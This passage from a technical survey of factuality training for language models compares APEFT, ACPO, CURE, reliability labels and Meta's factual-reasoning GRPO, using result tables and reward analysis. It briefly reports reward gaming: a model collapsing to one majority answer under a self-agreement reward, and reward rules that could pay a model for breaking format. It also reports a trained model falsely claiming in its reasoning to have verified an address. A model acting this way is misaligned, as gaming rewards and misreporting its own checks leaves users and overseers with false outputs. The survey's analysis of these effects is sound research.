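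For example, the claim that Ilse Varga took her doctorate in 1931 is false. If the model calls it false in six of ten replies and true in the other four, r is 0.6. The true-or-false question about this claim becomes the prompt for a new pair, with a "false" reply preferred and a "true" reply dispreferred. If all ten replies had given the same verdict, there would be no contradictory reply to pair with them, so only the middle group can supply pairs written entirely by the model.

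This process gave 2,063 atomic pairs for each model, which Yuan and colleagues mixed with the original biography pairs. The new pairs avoid the credit problem, but they train the model to judge claims it is given. Writing a biography requires the model to choose the claims itself, and nothing in the loss connects the two tasks.

As a control, Yuan and colleagues made another set of single-fact pairs from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They chose questions that were about celebrities in the training data and that the model answered inconsistently, then paired its right answers with its wrong ones. These pairs contrast answers to a question rather than verdicts on a claim, as the atomic pairs do.

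### What the atomic pairs improved

Averaging the published scores over the five losses makes the pattern easier to see:

| Model | Training pairs | Biographies | FAVA | False premises | Short questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | None | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama-2 | Biographies | 86.5 | 62.5 | 37.5 | 64.6 | 62.8 |
| Llama-2 | Biographies and trivia | 87.1 | 63.4 | 23.0 | 71.8 | 61.3 |
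| Llama-2 | Biographies and atomic | 87.9 | 64.9 | 35.9 | 68.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3 | None | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| Llama-3 | Biographies | 88.4 | 70.4 | 63.0 | 67.7 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3 | Biographies and trivia | 88.7 | 68.7 | 54.8 | 80.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3 | Biographies and atomic | 87.7 | 67.7 | 84.7 | 76.6 | 79.2 |

Adding the single-fact pairs raised Llama-2's FAVA precision under all five losses, by 1.3 to 3.6 points, which Yuan and colleagues cite as evidence that such pairs make long answers more accurate. But the pairs lowered Llama-3's FAVA precision under all five losses, by 1.5 to 4.5 points, and its biography precision under four of the five. Across both models, the pairs changed biography precision by +0.3 points and FAVA precision by −0.1, so on this evidence they had almost no overall effect on long answers.

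Yuan and colleagues report an average improvement of 3.45%. In averages recalculated from their table, the atomic pairs add 4.13 points over training on biographies alone, and the full method scores 3.42 points above the untrained models. The reported figure probably comes from the second comparison.

The four-test average mostly reflects the false-premise test, where scores ranged from 11% to 97%, while biography scores stayed between 82% and 92%. Adding atomic pairs to the biography pairs raised Llama-3's average by 6.8 points. False-premise questions contributed 5.4 of those points and short questions 2.2, while the two long-form tests together subtracted 0.8. Much of the gain only reversed the drop from training on biography pairs alone, and Llama-3 ended one point above its original average.

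The false-premise gains are also hard to interpret because every question in that test contains a mistake, so a model that objected to everything would always be right. Llama-3, which scored 96.8% with KTO and atomic pairs, may have become better at checking premises or just more likely to reject them. Testing it on questions with correct premises would show which. Training a model to call claims false might well make it object more often, but Yuan and colleagues do not report how many of the preferred verdicts were "false".

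The trivia control supports the same conclusion. Trivia pairs gave both models almost four more points on short questions than atomic pairs did, but far worse scores on false premises. Each kind of pair helped most on the test it resembled: the answers in trivia pairs helped the models answer questions, and the verdicts in atomic pairs helped them challenge claims. Neither kind helped Llama-3 on FAVA, the out-of-domain test closest to ordinary long-form writing.

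The table also seems to contain copying errors. The same three FAVA figures for Llama-3 (precision, correct claims and incorrect claims) appear for both CPO with trivia pairs and RSO with atomic pairs. Three biography figures are also identical for Llama-2 and Llama-3 under IPO with trivia pairs. Correcting these figures would hardly change the averages, but the drop in FAVA precision under RSO may not be real.

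### More pairs and wider score gaps

Yuan and colleagues also tested on Llama-2 whether more biography pairs, or pairs with a clearer winner, would solve the problem without atomic pairs.

With more pairs of the same kind, precision on biographies and FAVA soon stopped improving, while accuracy on short questions fell sharply, evidently as a side effect.

For the second test, they sorted pairs into three groups by the difference in factual precision between the two biographies, with gaps of up to 10 points, 10 to 20 points, and more than 20 points. They cut the groups to equal size, added a mixed group, and trained a model on each with DPO. Training on the 10-to-20-point group gave the best results on the out-of-domain tests.

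Evaluator error can explain why pairs with the narrowest score gaps did worse, but not why pairs with the widest gaps did too. Yuan and colleagues suggest that agreement with Wikipedia is a poor indicator of the model's own knowledge. Another possibility is that biographies with very different scores also differ more in length or style.

The plateau may be specific to adding more celebrity biographies, since Gu and colleagues saw no clear plateau with Mask-DPO's more varied topics.

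### Later evidence and rival explanations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, offer independent evidence of weak transfer. They retrained two other models, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Baichuan1-Chat, with FactTune-FS, FLAME and a third factuality method. Each method changed the average score across six benchmarks by less than one point. The benchmarks covered short factual questions, multiple-choice questions and general abilities. FactTune-FS raised the average by 0.2 points on Qwen2 and lowered it by 0.7 on Baichuan1.

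They blame the training signal for open-ended answers rather than under-alignment. That signal mixes accuracy with length and contains wrong verdicts on claims taken out of context. They therefore trained on short questions with a known answer, such as what year the first microwave amplifier was built. The model answered each question eight times, and they paired its correct answers with incorrect ones for DPO. These pairs resemble Yuan and colleagues' trivia pairs, but they covered 21 fields, and the models trained on no biographies.

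Both models improved on all the benchmarks. Accuracy on new short questions rose from 56.3% to 58.8% for Qwen2 and from 48.2% to 57.4% for Baichuan1. Adding more data continued to help, with diminishing returns. Zhang and colleagues showed that single-fact pairs transfer to other short tasks and to general helpfulness, but they did not score long answers claim by claim, so they did not test whether the pairs make biographies more accurate.

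The APEFT paper also reports FLAME's problem with outside answers in single-fact pairs. When Baichuan1 wrote the preferred answer from a reference text and the dispreferred one from memory, accuracy on short questions fell from 48.2% to 18.2%. APEFT avoids this because the model being trained writes both answers.

A comparison of short and long answers gives another reason to doubt that single-fact training carries over to long ones. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions one at a time and in groups of five within a longer request. Almost every model did better on questions asked one at a time, and for most models about a quarter of the facts were right in one format and wrong in the other. In the longer answers, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact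 requested to 30% on the fifth, although the later questions may also have been harder. A model may therefore get a fact right when asked for it alone but wrong in a biography, and pairs that present each claim alone give the model no practice in recalling facts while writing one.

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* seems to contradict the finding of weak transfer. One of the models it tested was Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Yuan and colleagues also used. After fine-tuning on filtered plot summaries, the model's precision on biographies rose from 31.6% to 55.2%, but its average biography shrank from 78 claims to 11, and it refused 45% of the requests. Transfer was not universal, since training on medical terms slightly lowered the model's precision on plots.

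Shorter answers may account for much of the difference between the two results. After DPO training, Yuan and colleagues' models made roughly as many claims as before, both in biographies and on FAVA. Their gains of two or three points on FAVA, though small, are better evidence of improved accuracy than a large gain from much shorter answers.

More recent work suggests that training on isolated claims can affect what a model writes. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) measure a model's confidence in a claim by comparing how likely its words are after a prompt for factual statements and after a prompt for non-factual ones. This comparison separates true from false claims better in English than in languages such as Hindi and Thai. After they trained a model to judge claims in other languages more as it does in English, its open-ended answers also became more factual. This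 doesn't show that APEFT's pairs work, because the method aligns the model's confidence across languages instead of pairing contradictory verdicts.

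## Training on the model's own confidence in each claim

FactTune-MC scored a claim by how often the model's sampled replies agreed, and APEFT had the model judge each claim several times. Both use the model's confidence as a signal that needs no documents or search engine. Some later methods extend this idea by comparing whole answers with each other. Others train the model to state its confidence in each claim and leave out the doubtful ones, but they still rely on an outside evaluator during training, so their models partly learn to predict that evaluator's verdicts.

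### When agreement indicates truth

If a model has learned the year of Ilse Varga's doctorate, most of its sampled biographies should give that year; otherwise, its guesses should vary. A claim that recurs across samples, or that the model rates as probably true, is therefore more likely to be correct. This reasoning fails when the model keeps making the same wrong guess. For example, if it associates Alpine botanists with Paris, every sample may wrongly say that Varga died there.

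Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters on short questions in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all meant the same as the model's wrong answer. The table shows how well four detectors separated Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers from its errors on TriviaQA, measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen error, so 0.5 is chance.

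| Detector | Errors that vary between samples | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| The model's own true-or-false rating | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Classifier using the model's internal activations | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a second model's activations | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Agreement among a model's answers detects errors that vary from answer to answer very well, but it is nearly useless for self-consistent errors, which the model repeats. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A second model helps detect self-consistent errors because they are often specific to one model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of those that Tan and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-14B.

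A model can also be confidently wrong about something it knows. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then added harmless text, such as a child asking for help with a school project, which made some answers wrong. In 10% to 40% of these errors, depending on the model and the measure of certainty, the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

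When only some of the sampled biographies contain an error the model is confident in, such as the claim that Varga died in Paris, the error raises their scores, and preference training makes it more common.

### Self-ratings in 2024

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, built DPO pairs from a model's ratings of its own claims. GPT-3.5 split each answer into claims and wrote a question for each claim. The model then rated the probability that each claim was a true answer to its question, and the researchers ranked the answers by their average rating. Because the model's ratings were overconfident, they first trained it to rate answers using questions with known answers.

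That outside information accounted for most of the gain. Training with the original ratings raised Llama-2-7B's FActScore precision on biographies from 40.5% to 42.7%, the same as the paper's retrained FactTune-MC, while using the trained rater raised it to 46.5%. The model trained with the trained rater wrote more correct claims than the original model (12.1 against 8.8) but also more incorrect ones (14.4 against 12.7). The trained rater was still weak where the model had little knowledge. On medical exam questions, its AUROC was only 0.60, up from 0.53 before training.

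### ACPO: comparing thirty answers with each other

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, from May 2025, removes both GPT-3.5 and the known answers. Its method, ACPO, builds each preference pair in five steps:

1. The model writes 30 answers to a question.
2. A standard text-processing tool splits them into sentences, and each sentence counts as one claim.
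3. A small embedding model turns every sentence into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar vectors.
4. A cluster with at least two sentences counts as consistent. A sentence that matches no other is inconsistent.
5. Each answer gets +1 for every sentence in a consistent cluster and −1 for every other sentence. The answers with the highest and lowest totals become the preferred and dispreferred answers.

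DPO then trains the model on these pairs. Suppose 20 of the 30 biographies of Varga mention the mosses of the eastern Alps, and only one mentions a Nobel Prize. Each biography that mentions the mosses gains a point for that claim, and the one that mentions the prize loses a point.

Embedding and clustering took 3.3 seconds per question, compared with 1,376 seconds for having GPT-4 write and check the claims, but they are crude. "She took her doctorate in Vienna in 1931" differs from the version with 1934 by a single digit, so the two could share a cluster and count as agreeing. Cluster size also seems to be the number of sentences, not answers. If so, an answer that repeats itself could create its own consistent cluster. ACPO may therefore be better at measuring whether a subject recurs than whether the details match.

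### ACPO against FactAlign

Both methods use LongFact questions for training, so BioGen, the set of biography requests from FActScore, is the out-of-domain test. All models in the table use greedy decoding, and FActScore measures precision.

| Model | Training | LongFact precision | LongFact claims | BioGen precision | BioGen claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 79.5% | 121.6 | 55.3% | 61.1 |
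| Llama-3-8B | FactAlign | 83.1% | 118.2 | 57.6% | 58.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | ACPO | 82.1% | 143.8 | 58.0% | 68.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | None | 79.8% | 91.1 | 42.9% | 85.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | FactAlign | 82.6% | 112.2 | 48.4% | 97.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | ACPO | 84.6% | 70.7 | 51.8% | 67.1 |

ACPO's precision is 1.2 points higher than FactAlign's on average. The paper's headline figure of 1.95 points comes from a comparison in which only ACPO's model answered without random sampling. Still, matching FactAlign, which checks claims against Wikipedia, is a strong result for a signal that uses no evidence. The gains on biographies were also at least as large as those on LongFact.

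The two models improved in different ways. Llama's biographies gained about five or six correct claims and one incorrect one. Phi's lost about two correct claims and 16 incorrect ones. FactAlign's version of Phi wrote about 12 more correct claims per biography than ACPO's, so a reader who wants detail might prefer it despite the lower precision.

Shorter answers alone don't explain Phi's gain. In the ACPO study, training Phi to prefer the shortest of the sampled answers cut its biographies to 10.6 claims, but precision stayed at 42.8%. This control is useful because few studies in the field include one.

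ACPO uses FActScore only in the final test, so the model could not learn FActScore's mistakes during training. The embedding model is also external, but it measures whether sentences are similar, not whether they are true.

### Repeated training on agreement

A second round of ACPO, using new answers from the trained Phi model, raised the average consistency score on biographies from 1.27 to 2.30 but lowered precision from 51.8% to 48.2%. The ACPO paper attributes this to overfitting, since the first round had already gone through its data 25 times.

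Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, saw the same pattern more clearly in mathematics. They rewarded a model whenever its answer matched the majority answer among its own 32 samples. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. On one training set, its accuracy on new problems peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward jumped. The model had learned to give nearly every problem the same final answer.

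The reward caused the problem, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. ACPO's first round avoids this because its clusters come from answers written before training, so the model can't change them. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), which studies majority-vote rewards, still describes when such training works as an open question.

### Writing claims with a stated confidence

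*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces CURE, a method that trains a model to write down its confidence in each claim. The model reasons about a question, then lists atomic claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A list about Varga might include "Varga was a botanist, 0.95" and "Varga took her doctorate in 1931, 0.40". When the model answers a user, it drops every claim below 0.8 and writes the answer from the rest.

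In the first of three training stages, the model learns the format from about 3,000 examples. VeriScore checks the claims in these examples, and a larger model corrects the confidences to match the verdicts. A round of GRPO then rewards lists that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.

The second stage trains calibration with DPO. The model writes four lists, and the one whose confidences fit VeriScore's verdicts worst becomes the dispreferred answer. The larger model then rewrites that answer's confidences and the explanations for them to produce the preferred answer. Both answers contain the same claims, so the pair trains the model almost entirely on confidence.

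The third stage uses GRPO to make the claims themselves more accurate. For a list y of N claims, the reward is

$$r(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}(z_k-\epsilon)$$

where z_k is 1 if VeriScore supports claim k and 0 otherwise, and ε is a fixed cost per claim, set to 0.6. A list that breaks the format or fails the checks on relevance, checkability or faithfulness gets −1 instead. The reward affects only the tokens that make up the claims. Tokens that express confidence are masked, so this stage doesn't directly train them.

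### What a claim must be worth

A supported claim adds 1 − ε to the reward and an unsupported one subtracts ε. If the probability that a claim is supported is p, including it changes the expected reward by

$$p(1-\epsilon)-(1-p)\epsilon = p-\epsilon$$

With ε = 0.6, a claim raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be supported. A claim with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.2 on average, and one with a probability of 0.4 subtracts 0.2.

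Factual precision instead sets a standard that depends on the rest of the answer. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be right than the answer's current average, so a model whose other claims are 90% reliable would gain by dropping one that is 80% reliable. The first Varga biography, with four true claims out of six, has a precision of 0.67, while the bare sentence "Ilse Varga was a botanist" scores 1. Under the cost rule, both score 0.4 (4 − 6 × 0.6 and 1 − 0.6), while a biography with only the four true claims scores 1.6. The cost rule therefore rewards the model for dropping the false year and the false place of death, but not for dropping the claim about mosses.

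The appendix to *Only Say What You Know* derives the general rule. If stating something true gains u₁ and stating something false costs u₂, it is best to state it when its probability of being true is at least

$$\tau^*=\frac{u_2}{u_1+u_2}$$

CURE's reward uses u₁ = 0.4 and u₂ = 0.6. ACPO's scores of +1 and −1 give a threshold of 0.5, applied to agreement instead of truth. This helps explain why ACPO lengthened Llama's answers and shortened Phi's. A larger share of Phi's clusters were inconsistent, so an extra sentence was more likely to lower its score. With ACPO's penalty removed, inconsistency no longer lowered the score, and Phi wrote 99.7 claims per biography at 46.9% precision, instead of 67.1 claims at 51.8%.

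The cost rule also has weaknesses. It gives 0.4 for every trivial truth that the evaluator accepts. The relevance check should catch some of these, but the formula has no penalty for repetition. A well-formed list with two supported claims out of ten scores −4, while a malformed list scores −1, so on hard questions the model could score higher by breaking the format.

The threshold also applies to the probability that the evaluator accepts a claim, rather than the probability that the claim is true. If the evaluator accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, including a claim raises the expected reward once the claim is about 57% likely to be true. But if a search can confirm only half of the true claims about obscure people, including even a certainly true claim about them lowers the expected reward by 0.1. The model then learns to leave out such facts even when it knows them.

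### Why calibration and accuracy need separate training

Liu and Wang also tried combining the second and third stages in one GRPO reward. For each claim with stated confidence q, they added 1 − (z − q)², which is highest when q matches the verdict z. About 95% of the model's confidences then rose above 0.9. They attribute this partly to the model's improvement, which made most claims correct, so high confidence was usually right. They also note that GRPO compares whole lists, whose scores differ mainly because the claims differ, and this obscures the signal about confidence.

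The combined reward also removes the threshold. With perfect calibration, q equals p, and the expected reward for a claim becomes

$$p+1-p(1-p)-0.6=0.4+p^2$$

This is positive for any p, so the model gains even by adding a claim that is certainly false, as long as it states a confidence of zero.

### What CURE's stages contributed

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. VeriScore measures precision, and AUROC measures how well the confidences separate supported claims from unsupported ones. The untrained model's confidences come from its token probabilities.

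| Training so far | LongFact precision | LongFact AUROC | Biography precision | Biography AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.591 | 45.7% | 0.691 |
| Format examples | 85.1% | 0.655 | 51.5% | 0.620 |
| Format rewards | 83.7% | 0.598 | 49.2% | 0.618 |
| Calibration with DPO | 89.8% | 0.656 | 64.7% | 0.688 |
| Per-claim reward with GRPO | 90.2% | 0.669 | 65.9% | 0.676 |

Calibration brought the largest gain on biographies, 15.5 points, although its preference pairs left the claims unchanged. The gain probably came from the filter, which removes claims with confidence below 0.8. After calibration, the model gives doubtful claims lower confidence scores, so the filter removes more of them. The per-claim reward added only 1.2 points on biographies and 0.4 on LongFact. On FactBench, calibration raised precision from 78.1% to 82.5%, and the reward raised it to 84.4%.

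The confidences are still weak predictors of whether a claim is supported. An AUROC of 0.67 means a supported claim gets a higher confidence than an unsupported one about two times in three. On biographies, the untrained model's token probabilities did slightly better than CURE's stated confidences. Dropping the untrained model's least probable claims would therefore be an important comparison, but Liu and Wang report that model's precision only without a filter.

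The precision comparison is also somewhat biased towards CURE, because VeriScore extracted claims from the other models' finished answers but checked CURE's own list of claims directly. It therefore misses any errors that CURE introduces when it turns the list into prose. On FactRBench, which lists the facts a good answer should contain, CURE's recall stayed competitive with the untrained model's.

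The amount of detail kept depends on both the filter threshold and ε. Raising the filter's confidence threshold trades recall for precision without retraining. The value of ε determines which combinations of precision and recall are available, and 0.6 gave the best ones. Recall fell at ε = 1, as the formula predicts, because no claim can then earn a positive reward.

VeriScore supplies labels in every stage of CURE and also scores the final test, so the model may have learned VeriScore's biases along with the facts. The method transferred to a second model, Qwen3-4B, raising its precision on FactBench from 53.2% to 80.4%, but its precision on biographies reached only 24.6%. The experiments include no test designed to measure distribution shift.

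Checking new claims throughout GRPO is also slow. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do the checking in advance. They sample eight answers per question from the base model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and use the supported ones as a checklist. They also train a small model on the verdicts to evaluate claims that aren't on the list, so the GRPO reward requires no searches. They describe the reward as derived entirely from the base model's internal knowledge, but the checklist and the small model both depend on the Wikipedia checks.

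### Reliability labels inside the reasoning

*Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, applies the same idea to models that reason before answering. Such a model may include a doubtful year in its reasoning and then state it as fact in its answer. The method, Calibration-Aware Generation, lets the model explore freely but trains it to label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable and to base its answer on the reliable steps.

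To make the training data, the model answers 5,000 questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit requests for explanations. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and 0.4 worked well across models and test sets. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or softening whatever depends on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. Lin and colleagues suspected that training on FLAME's retrieval-assisted answers could teach a model to state facts it had never learned, a problem these edits therefore mostly avoid.

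The model learns from these examples by ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Smaller models then go through on-policy distillation, in which they write answers and learn to match a larger trained model's probabilities for each next token.

### Comparison with two factuality rewards

The experiments compare this method with two GRPO rewards. One combines VeriScore precision with bonuses for detail and relevance. The other, Binary RAR, gives an answer a reward of 1 if retrieved documents don't contradict it and 0 otherwise. The table shows averages over five test sets. Recall is approximated as in F1@K, so it stops increasing once an answer has K supported claims.

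| Model | Training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reliability labels | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Labels and distillation | 69.7 | 76.8 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 62.7 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | VeriScore reward | 64.9 | 81.1 | 69.2 |
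| Qwen3-14B | Binary RAR | 63.8 | 80.7 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Reliability labels | 72.5 | 78.8 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reliability labels | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

Reliability labels raised precision by 8 to 11 points, whereas neither reward raised it by more than 2.5 points. Llama's large F1@K gains under the two rewards came from extra detail. The same team appears to have trained all the models, so the rewards may not have been tuned as their own designers would have tuned them.

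Recall understates how much the answers lost. Qwen3-14B's final answers became 61% shorter, yet its recall fell by only one point. Some of the missing text was probably wrong or empty, but recall also misses some losses because it is capped at K correct claims. An answer that drops from 2K correct claims to K loses half of them but keeps full recall.

Including the labels in training improved results beyond training on the edited answers alone. Qwen3-14B averaged 73.1 F1@K with the full method, compared with 69.7 when it trained on the edited answers without labels in its reasoning. For Llama, the figures were 71.8 and 67.8. As expected, marking unreliable steps as reliable while the model was writing made its answers longer, and marking reliable steps as unreliable made them shorter.

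The evidence on unfamiliar questions is better here than for CURE, because the training questions came only from ELI5 and the test questions came from other datasets. Biography precision rose from 35.8% to 48.4% for Qwen3-14B and from 41.4% to 52.2% for Llama. VeriScore produced both the training labels and these scores, so some of the gain may reflect its biases. But the method also beat the baselines on PopQA and GPQA, which have known answers and are scored without VeriScore.

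## Meta's factual reasoning model: claim scores as a live reward

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, published *Learning to Reason for Factuality* in August 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Its reward is one of the two that *Only Say What You Know* used for comparison. The model writes new answers throughout training, and an evaluator checks every claim against web search results within seconds. They call their method the first online one for long-form factuality, although RLFH had already trained on live claim-level checks in 2024. Unlike RLFH, their method searches the web during training and teaches the model to reason before it answers.

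Developers had trained earlier reasoning models mainly on mathematics and programming, and those models made more factual errors than similar models without reasoning. On six sets of long-form questions, average precision under VeriScore was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning. For QwQ-32B and its counterpart Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 38.3% and 51.4%. Chen and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn to reason in a way that makes its answers more accurate. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which normally answers without a long chain of reasoning.

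### Synthetic questions and a supervised start

The training questions had to resemble what people really ask and require factual answers. Chen and colleagues first had a language model pick such questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, but many of its picks were poor. They then had Llama 4 write new questions, using four WildChat prompts to show it variety and two LongFact questions from outside the test set to show it what factual questions look like. The resulting 7,000 questions include ones about how anti-reflective coatings work and how credit card companies calculate interest. Supervised fine-tuning used 3,000 of them, and DPO and GRPO used the other 4,000.

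For the supervised stage, the original Llama model received two handwritten examples of careful reasoning. In one, about the Pech Merle cave in France, the reasoning states that three teenagers discovered the cave in 1922 and lists several possible names for them. The answer leaves out the names because they are uncertain. Llama generated ten answers in this format to each question and was then trained on the most precise one. This raised average precision from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5, probably because choosing answers by precision alone favoured those with fewer claims.

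### Pairs of equal length

The DPO baseline starts from the fine-tuned model. The responses in each preference pair differ by more than ten points in precision but only by up to about 10% in length (see the FactTune section). The length condition seems to have worked, since DPO raised the number of supported claims from 17.5 to 25.7 while raising precision.

Two answers of similar length can still differ in relevance. Suppose one 300-word answer describes a lawyer's cases and the other describes the law in general. The general answer may well have higher precision, and DPO would then train the model to prefer it.

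### Three terms and an extra one

GRPO replaces the pairs with a reward for each answer y to a question x:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}(y\succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The last term adds a bonus μ if a judge prefers y to a reference answer y_ref. A response that doesn't follow the format of reasoning first and final answer second gets a reward of −1 instead. VeriScore checks only the final answer, so a false statement in the reasoning doesn't lower the reward unless the final answer repeats it.

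The table gives the value of the first two terms for three answers, using natural logarithms.

| Supported claims | Plain precision | F/(T+1), λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| 20 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims, but it also favours longer answers. It has the same effect as adding one false claim to every answer, which lowers the score of a five-claim answer much more than that of a 50-claim answer. The bare sentence "Ilse Varga was a botanist" scores 1/2, while the six-claim biography with two errors scores 4/7, or 0.57. Under plain precision, the sentence would score 1 and the biography 0.67.

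This effect fades quickly. As with plain precision, a new claim helps only if its chance of passing exceeds the current F/(T+1). That threshold is 50% after one supported claim, 83% after five out of five and 98% after 50 out of 50. The detail term lowers the threshold. When 20 of 25 claims are supported, the next claim needs a 77% chance of passing without the detail term, 76% with λ = 0.01 and 68% with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, this answer also scores higher than a flawless answer with five claims, despite its five errors.

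Chen and colleagues set λ to zero for their main model, so it has no explicit reward for detail. But Amatya and colleagues point out that the first term still favours the longer of two equally precise answers.

The reward does not encourage the model to refuse. An answer with no checkable claims scores zero on the first two terms, and so does an answer whose claims are all false. Guessing can therefore raise the reward but not lower it, unless the judge prefers the refusal. CURE's reward, by contrast, subtracts a fixed penalty for each claim, so a list of false claims gets a negative score.

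The judge is the original Llama model. A single prompt asks it to write its own reference answer and then decide which answer is better. The prompt tells it not to check the facts, leaving VeriScore to measure accuracy. This setup takes little compute, but the judge is no larger than the model it judges.

Chen and colleagues train with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so small differences that may be evaluator error have little influence.

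### From two minutes to five seconds

Each of the roughly 4,000 questions gets four answers, so one pass through the data requires about 16,000 evaluations. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer. Checking the answers one after another would take 22 days at that speed, but 22 hours at five seconds each.

Chen and colleagues cut the average time to under five seconds by doing the same work in parallel. The original program extracts claims one sentence at a time. Theirs sends all the sentences to a language model in one batch, and later sends all the claims to be verified in another. It also sends its Google searches without waiting for each to return.

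The speed requires a lot of hardware. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B extract and verify the claims, using 32 Nvidia H100 processors just for this. Another 32 processors train the model and eight generate its answers, for a total of 72. *VeriFastScore* reduces the work by training one 8-billion-parameter model to extract and verify all the claims together.

### Results on six question sets

The table shows averages over LongFact, FAVA, Biography, FactBench, Alpaca Fact and Factory, a set of difficult questions checked by people. For the win rate, GPT-4o compares each trained model's answers with the original model's.

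| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| Supervised stage | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Supervised stage and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Supervised stage and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model trained with GRPO made 23% more supported claims than the original model and about half as many unsupported ones (10.8 per answer, down from 22.1), so shorter answers don't explain the gain in precision. As measured by VeriScore, this 8-billion-parameter model was also more precise than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 and gave almost as much detail.

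DPO nearly matched GRPO on precision, but GPT-4o judged its answers less helpful, preferring the original model's in 62% of comparisons. DPO's win rate was below 50% on all six sets, with a low of 30.1% on Factory. GRPO's average win rate exceeded 50% mostly because of LongFact (65.2%) and Biography (59.8%). On the other four sets, it averaged 50.4%.

The precision gains carried over well to unfamiliar questions. LongFact, which supplied examples for the synthetic questions, had the smallest gain, at 19.4 points. Precision on biographies rose by 21.2 points, although the sample training questions are mostly about how things work. Factory had the largest gain, at 32.6 points, from 22.2% to 54.8%. However, all six question sets call for long, informative answers.

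When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, for example, the original model invented a founder and a deadly riot, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model left out such details and added the hospital's address. But it gave the address twice and padded the answer, for instance by calling the hospital "easily accessible to a large population". In its reasoning, it also claimed to have "verified" the address before, although it had no way to look anything up.

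How much the reasoning itself contributes is unclear, because Chen and colleagues don't compare their model with one trained with the same reward but without reasoning. The length of the reasoning rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. When they had another model classify the strategies in the reasoning, they found a lot of synthesis, summarizing and explaining, whereas reasoning about mathematics relies more on self-checking and backtracking.

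### True statements that don't answer the question

Chen and colleagues also trained models with different parts of the reward. All the trained models in this table use GRPO after the supervised stage.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | n/a | n/a | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision term only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
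| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (main model) | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
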